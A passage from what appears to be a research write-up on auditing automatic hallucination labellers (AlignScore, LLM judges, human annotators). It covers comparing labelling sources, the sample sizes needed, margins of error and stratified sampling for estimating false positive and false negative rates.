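| Label | What it measures | Who or what decides | Measured error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities checked on the web | Factual correctness of details | Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 19% of planted errors missed, 16% of unchanged entities flagged | A search-based check of every answer |
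| Claims checked by search | Support on the web or in Wikipedia | Automatic verifier | None, treated as an oracle | $6.60 per 1,000 claims with web search |
| Claims checked from memory | Agreement with GPT-4o's knowledge | GPT-4o | None reported | $1.20 to $1.70 per 1,000 claims |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning | Entailment judge | Misses repeated errors by design | Ten extra answers, then comparisons between them |
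| Sampled error rate | Chance of a wrong answer | Matching rule and reference | Occasional errors acknowledged | Ten answers and ten checks per question |
| Human spans | Faithfulness to a supplied text | Majority of three people | Kappa of 0.39 to 0.55 | Three readings of every output |

### How to audit a labeller

AlignScore's results varied widely between datasets, so published error rates are a poor guide to the error rates on a new one. An audit measures those rates directly, and the same procedure works for AlignScore, a newer consistency checker or an LLM judge.

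1. Write down the property the probe should detect, including whether a true addition counts as good. The choice of criterion alone can change a labeller's apparent accuracy enormously.
2. Draw a random sample of the outputs that need labels, from every dataset and from both short and long answers.
3. Have people label the sample without seeing the automatic labels. A second person should label part of it independently, and the two should discuss their disagreements.
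4. Use part of the sample to choose the scorer's threshold.
5. On the rest, calculate the false positive and false negative rates separately for each dataset and length group.

Steps 4 and 5 need different sets of answers. The threshold that performs best on a small sample usually does so partly by chance, so its error rates would look too low if measured on the same answers. CH-Wang and colleagues followed this rule when they compared their probes with SummaC and other metrics. They chose the thresholds on validation data and reported results on a separate test set.

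### How many answers to label

The precision of an estimated rate $r$ depends on the number $n$ of answers behind it. An approximate 95% interval is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If the scorer flags 30 of 100 good answers, the measured false positive rate is 0.3, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.09. The true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 39%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

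| Good answers in the sample | Margin for a false positive rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |

Here $n$ counts only the good answers. If 30% of outputs are hallucinated, a researcher has to label about 143 answers to find 100 good ones, which leaves only about 43 hallucinated ones for estimating the false negative rate. Finding 100 hallucinated answers requires labeling about 333. Repeating this for two length groups in each of three datasets requires about 2,000 labels, or 167 hours at five minutes each.

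A smaller audit can still detect the most harmful patterns. In an earlier example, a scorer wrongly flagged 5% of good short answers and 50% of good long ones, which was enough to make a probe rank answers in the wrong order. With 25 good answers of each length, the margin of error on this 45-point difference is about 21 points, so the problem would be obvious. A difference between 30% and 40% would remain uncertain even with 100 of each.

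The simple formula for the margin of error fails when the audit finds no errors. If the scorer labels all 100 good answers correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a scorer with a true error rate of 3% would still label all 100 correctly about 5% of the time, so the audit can rule out only error rates above roughly 3%.

Many claims from a few answers are also less informative than the same number spread across many answers, because claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together. Sampling many answers and checking one or two claims from each is safer.

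The two main checks by Obeso and colleagues show that a large sample isn't enough. The 80.6% detection rate is based on 904 planted errors, so its margin of error is only about 3 points, or slightly more because many errors share a text. But that rate applies to errors planted in Wikipedia material. The other check used 50 entities from real model answers, which are the right kind of data, but the margin on its 84% agreement is about 10 points, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

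### When hallucinations are rare

If few outputs are hallucinated, a researcher can save work by checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, but the calculation must then restore the original proportions. For example, if AlignScore flags 300 of 1,000 answers and people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones, each flagged answer they check should count as three answers and each unflagged one as seven.

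| AlignScore's label | Answers | Checked | Hallucinated among those checked | Estimated hallucinated | Estimated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucinated" | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| "Good" | 700 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 630 |

The estimated false positive rate is 120/750, or 16%, and the estimated false negative rate is 70/250, or 28%. Calculating the rates directly from the 200 checked answers would give a false positive rate of 40/130, or 31%, and a false negative rate of 10/70, or 14%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the false positive rate is the higher of the two. The margins of error also need a formula that accounts for the unequal sampling.

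### Errors in the human labels, and the final test

Annotators' mistakes make the scorer look worse in an audit. If they are wrong about 10% of answers, even a perfect scorer will seem to have a 10% error rate. When agreement between annotators is as low as it was for the news summaries in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, much of the apparent error may come from doubtful cases. The researcher can have a third person settle these, or report the scorer's error rates with and without them.

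Once the error rates are known, the researcher can use them to correct the probe, with separate rates for short and long answers if these differ. To test it, the researcher then needs another set of human-labelled answers that were not used to choose the threshold, estimate the error rates or select the probe. With 100 hallucinated and 100 good answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06. That is precise enough to tell a useful probe from a useless one, but not to detect a gain as small as the 0.027 from using sampled error rates.
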